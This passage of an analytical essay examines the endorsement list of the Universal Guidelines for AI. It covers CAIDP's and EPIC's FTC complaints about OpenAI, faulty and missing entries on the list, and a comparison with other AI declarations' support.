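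CAIDP could have made a better argument by citing governments that had begun to take up some of the same ideas. Kisselburgh and Rotenberg had already pointed to proposals to ban social scoring in the EU's AI Act and in a UNESCO recommendation. But those were not US policies, and scoring is not among the five guidelines that CAIDP quoted against OpenAI. The complaint instead uses the number of endorsements as a substitute for an official act.

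The legal analysis also overstates the role of public policy. CAIDP wrote that the Commission "is expected to consider" established policies, a phrase EPIC had used on the HireVue page. Under the statute, which CAIDP's own footnote quotes in full, the Commission "may" consider such policies but may not use them as a primary basis.

CAIDP's complaint also cited the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It listed the letter's first 25 signers by name, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The names were more useful to the FTC than a total, because an official could look them up. CAIDP could also have named signers of the Guidelines, who include several eminent computer scientists.

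The FTC investigated OpenAI. CAIDP at first objected that the FTC had not even acknowledged its complaint. It filed a supplement on 10 July 2023, and within days newspapers reported that an investigation was under way. CAIDP (2023) said this was the investigation it had requested, and that the FTC's document "closely traces" the main issues in its complaint.

The complaint may have helped to prompt the investigation, but the similarity between them is weak evidence of this. The investigation reportedly concerned privacy, data security and false statements about people, which were by then well-known problems with ChatGPT. OpenAI had disclosed a leak of users' data in March. CAIDP credited its complaint, not the endorsements, with helping to prompt the investigation. In November 2023 it was still urging the FTC to move the investigation forward and order safeguards.

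#### EPIC's return to official sources, 2024

EPIC hardly used the Guidelines in its own complaint about OpenAI, filed in October 2024. In the new *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), it named four established public policies: the OECD Principles, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. All four came from the US government or had its endorsement. EPIC also described the law correctly this time, writing that the Commission "may" consider such policies.

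EPIC cited the Guidelines once, near the end of its filing with the FTC, where it asked the agency to make OpenAI comply with "established public policy frameworks." It listed them between the OECD Principles and the executive order, without giving the number of endorsers or mentioning AAAS. In 2018 EPIC had few official American statements on AI to cite, and the signatures helped fill the gap, but by 2024 it had better material.

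Official policies have their own weakness, since a new government can withdraw them. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, less than three months after EPIC relied on it.

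## What the list cannot show

The published list of endorsers contains some obvious mistakes, but removing them barely changes the totals. Even a fully corrected list would have two larger gaps, because nobody recorded who declined to sign and it is hard to tell how many signers judged the Guidelines independently of the people who wrote them.

### Faulty entries

CAIDP lists 76 organizations under its 2018 heading. One, listed as being in Fiji, has a name of thirteen random letters and digits that resembles the text spam programs leave in web forms. Two Dutch entries, Bm-support.org and the Business Management Support Foundation, appear to be the same group, entered once by web address and once by full name. The list also includes both the Boston Global Forum and AI World Society, a project of the Michael Dukakis Institute, whose director also headed the forum.

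Mexico's education ministry, the Secretaría de Educación Pública, is also on the list. The sponsors were asking governments to endorse the guidelines, so the ministry's endorsement would have been a major success for them, yet there is no sign that they ever mentioned it and no known official decision behind it. More likely, an employee or a teacher entered their employer's name on the form. One individual signer gave the national teachers' union as an affiliation, so the form had reached people in Mexican education.

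Dropping the Fijian entry and the ministry, and merging the two pairs, leaves 72 organizations. A stricter count of 70 would also exclude EPIC, which was endorsing its own text, and a one-word entry from Nepal that could be spam or the name of a small group. EPIC claimed "more than 60" organizations for years, and CAIDP told the FTC in 2023 that there were 70. Both figures are consistent with even the stricter count.

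The individual total changes even less, since only three people appear twice. John Podesta is listed once as founder of the Center for American Progress and once as "Prof." A French data protection specialist signed once as an independent expert and once as retired, and the Mexican union member signed with and without a title. They seem either to have forgotten that they had signed or to have wanted to correct their first entry.

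Some other entries are careless. One person gave "friend" as an affiliation. Two typed what look like personal tax numbers into the same field, which one would expect a privacy group to remove. But real people can give careless answers, and an odd name is weak evidence that an entry is fake. One name that reads like a joke in German is also a Somali surname. Removing all 54 entries without an affiliation would still leave 273 people, more than the 250 that EPIC claimed until mid-2021 but fewer than the 300 it claimed later. That test is much too strict, since it would remove Bruce Schneier and Sherry Turkle.

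Other campaigns' lists have similar problems. The Budapest Open Access Initiative's *View Organization Signatures*, a list of supporters of free access to research, has a line of bitcoin spam among its 1,944 organizations. A 2024 version of the Montréal Declaration's *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration* lists Prologue.AI and Prologue AI one after the other and includes a political party among government institutions. Staff of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal for international bans on the most dangerous uses of AI, review every submission before publishing it, but their list still includes one Bangladeshi network twice.

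It is unclear what checks EPIC made. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit behind several large open letters on AI, verifies e-mail addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review each signature. Anyone who read the Guidelines' list of 76 organizations would have noticed the Fijian entry, but it was still there after five years. This matters more for the entries that look normal, because if nobody removed a random string, probably nobody asked whether the person signing for a university or company had the authority to.

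### Fiji, Afghanistan and the Comoros

Errors that hardly affect the total can matter a great deal in a breakdown by country. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) examines how far countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania take part in making rules for AI. In a short passage on the Guidelines, it names 20 places whose policy experts and civil society groups were "in attendance" in 2018, including Afghanistan, the Comoros and Fiji.

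They cite CAIDP for this and almost certainly took the places from its list of endorsers. This is an inference, since they do not describe how they compiled the names. All 20 places are on the 2018 list, and none of the countries that first appear in the 2023 round, such as Pakistan and Uganda, is among them. Fiji is the strongest evidence, because it is hard to think of any other source that would connect it with the Guidelines.

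The support behind some of the 20 is very thin:

| Place | Entries on the 2018 list |
|---|---|
| Fiji | The random string |
| Nepal | The unexplained one-word organization |
| Afghanistan | Two individuals: one gave "friend" as an affiliation, and the other has a firm listed under Canada |
| Saudi Arabia | One individual with no affiliation |
| Bangladesh | Two individuals with no affiliation |
| Comoros | One individual, who gave a radio station |
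| Kenya | One organization, KICTANet |
| Panama | One organization, IPANDETEC |

The two Afghan entries are probably errors. The list uses formal country names such as "Korea, Republic of", which suggests that signers chose a country from a standard menu. Afghanistan normally comes first in such menus, so a person who skipped the question could easily have been listed under it. The Comoros entry looks genuine, and the Kenyan and Panamanian organizations are real digital rights groups. But Fiji and Afghanistan should come off Okolo and Raji's list, and Nepal probably should too.

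The bigger mistake is to take an endorsement as evidence that the signer attended the Brussels event, because people signed on a website and could do so from anywhere, before the event or long after it. Some signers from these countries may well have attended, since EPIC offered scholarships to bring NGOs to Brussels, but only an attendance record could confirm it.

The misreading also weakens Okolo and Raji's own case. They argue that real inclusion means helping to originate agreements, and that it is not enough for countries to "sign onto agreements after they have been drafted". The list records only names added to a finished text, so it would have been a good example of the shallow participation they criticize. Reading it as a list of people who were present at the drafting makes the process look more inclusive than the evidence allows.

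### Who is missing

No national government endorsed the Guidelines, unless one counts the Mexican entry. Google, Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Facebook and OpenAI are not listed as organizations, though one Google employee signed personally in 2018 and one Microsoft employee did in 2023. The list also includes no trade unions, and Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, Access Now and the Electronic Frontier Foundation are not on it.

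It is surprising that the rights groups Amnesty and Access Now are absent from the list, because they work on the same problems as EPIC and would have agreed with much of the text. The absence of governments and large AI developers is less surprising, because governments seldom sign declarations by NGOs and a large developer would have been accepting new duties for itself.

Several of the missing organizations had statements of their own. Amnesty and Access Now wrote the Toronto Declaration (Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, 2022), which deals with equality and discrimination in machine learning. EPIC and its partners listed it among the references in their explanatory memorandum. Its existence also contradicts a claim, repeated by the Budapest archive OSA Archivum, that the Guidelines were "the first human rights framework for AI".

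A 2019 survey of ethics guidelines by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena lists more organizations with their own texts on AI. UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions, had published ten principles for ethical AI in 2017. The Electronic Frontier Foundation was one of the issuers of a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI each had principles or a charter. An organization with its own text has less reason to sign somebody else's, but Privacy International endorsed the Guidelines after writing a paper on AI with the free-expression group Article 19, which did not endorse them.

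None of this shows that any organization refused to sign. There is no known record of which organizations EPIC approached. A group might never have seen the invitation or might have been unable to get a board decision in time. It might also have objected to one of the twelve principles, and the form offered no way to sign with a reservation. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), by contrast, is published alongside a partial endorsement from the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American union federation. The institute supports the "spirit" of the declaration's principles and adds its own demands about work.

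Nobody can work out a rate of support without knowing how many people declined to sign. More than 300 signatures would be remarkable agreement if EPIC had put the text to 400 specialists, but would mean much less if 20,000 people had seen the invitation.

### Ties to the sponsors

EPIC is on its own list of endorsers. Rotenberg did not add his name, but the signers include Lorraine Kisselburgh, who had helped to develop the text, and Anita Allen, who sat on EPIC's board. Rotenberg was also a member of the standards committee of AI World Society, a project that endorsed the Guidelines. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute, the Guidelines formed part of the first layer of AI World Society's seven-layer model for a society with AI, so the project was endorsing a document it had already built into its plans.

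Some signers also had reason to like the Guidelines because the text draws on their work. The memorandum's references include four books, three of them by signers: Garry Kasparov, Cathy O'Neil and Frank Pasquale. The fourth is by Joseph Weizenbaum, who died in 2008.

A few cases cannot show how common such ties were. Comparing the list with the October 2018 membership of EPIC's advisory board of outside experts would give a much better measure.

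Ties between signatories matter because agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it separately. If 300 strangers each read the text and judged it sound, every signature would add evidence. Signatures from 300 people who simply trusted Rotenberg would be closer to evidence of one person's judgment. The actual list presumably falls somewhere between these two cases.

The sponsors can fairly reply that nearly every campaign begins with people the organizers know. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles*, one of the best-known early statements on AI, came out of an invitation-only conference. People also often join a network because they already agree with it, and many of the Guidelines' signers had built their reputations independently of EPIC. Schneier and Shoshana Zuboff had written about surveillance for years and had no need to please Rotenberg by signing a text they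 thought foolish.

This shows that EPIC did not pad the list with friends. It is weaker evidence that the signers reached their views independently, because eminent and sincere people can still have learned their views from one another. Support from people who usually disagree would be more persuasive, but a campaign among privacy scholars and consumer groups was unlikely to produce much of it.

### Compared with other statements

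The Pro-Human AI Declaration came closer to showing support from beyond one social circle. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), which announced it, describes a coalition of faith groups, conservative media voices, labor unions and progressive organizations. The signers include Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. It is unlikely that those two signed because of shared social connections.

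The table compares the Guidelines with that declaration and three other statements. The figures for those four come from their organizers, as of 2026. The figures for the Guidelines are a count of CAIDP's entries from both rounds of signing.

| Statement | Support | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | 5,720 signatories | Guide AI research, its ethics and the handling of long-term risks |
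| The Guidelines (2018) | 444 individuals, 76 organizations | Give people rights over AI decisions and impose duties on institutions |
| Montréal Declaration (2018) | 306 organizations | Set ethical guidelines for developing AI |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) | More than 300 prominent figures, more than 90 organizations | Get governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026 |
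| Pro-Human AI Declaration (2026) | 908 individuals, 313 organizations | Keep people in control of AI and make companies liable for harm |

The Montréal figure leaves out individuals. Of the four statements with a separate figure for organizations, the Guidelines have the fewest organizations. The Asilomar Principles have about thirteen times as many signatories as the Guidelines have individual signers.

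The size of an endorsement list depends heavily on the sponsor's reach and persistence. The Future of Life Institute has more than 70,000 newsletter subscribers. The Montréal Declaration had 277 organizations in September 2024 and was still gaining them in 2026, more than seven years after its launch. A longer list is therefore very little evidence that the principles are right.

The rules for signing also differ. The Red Lines organizers invite people "of significant standing or achievement", so their 300 signers are meant to be prominent, while EPIC invited anyone who agreed with the Guidelines to sign. The Red Lines organizers also count their signers in useful categories, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Their *Individual Signatories* list includes staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, a group almost entirely missing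 from the Guidelines' list.

A Red Lines signature commits a person to less than a Guidelines signature does. The Red Lines organizers give examples of possible prohibitions but do not ask anyone to endorse a particular one. A Guidelines signature covers twelve specific principles, so it is more informative. A detailed text can still attract wide support, as the Pro-Human declaration did with 33 principles, several of them more contentious than anything in the Guidelines.

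Two of these campaigns also gathered evidence that signatures cannot provide. Université de Montréal and its partners spent more than a year on research and consultation with citizens, officials, companies and professional bodies before they released their text, according to *Developing AI in a responsible way* (2018). The sponsors of the Pro-Human AI Declaration published a poll of 1,004 likely American voters, in which 80% preferred human control with strong oversight to fast, lightly regulated development. A poll can mislead through its wording, but it includes people who disagree, whom a list of endorsers leaves out.

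### The Guidelines in scholarly surveys

Researchers who compare AI principles have studied the text of the Guidelines but not the signatures. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) included the Guidelines among 27 proposals within about two months of their launch. It searched each proposal for keywords on ten topics, such as fairness, privacy and safety, and measured how many topics the proposal covered. It did not take into account how many people supported each proposal.

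Jobin and colleagues found 84 documents that met their criteria: each came from an institution, referred explicitly to AI, took an ethical position and was in one of five languages. The Guidelines would have met these criteria without any signatures. The in-house commitments of the Finnish bank OP Group count equally in the totals. Jobin and colleagues cite the Guidelines for their content, for example as one of the texts that place responsibility on "institutions", while others name developers or designers.

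The survey by Jobin and colleagues found no guidelines from any African or South American country, apart from those of international bodies. The Universal Guidelines have signers in Ghana, Nigeria, Brazil and Argentina, so the list has the advantage of including people whom a survey of published documents misses.

Inclusion in such surveys is weak evidence of influence, because they are meant to include everything that qualifies. Zeng and colleagues found that no proposal was complete and argued for combining them in a common framework "instead of directly adopting any", which conflicts with EPIC's campaign for governments to adopt the Guidelines.
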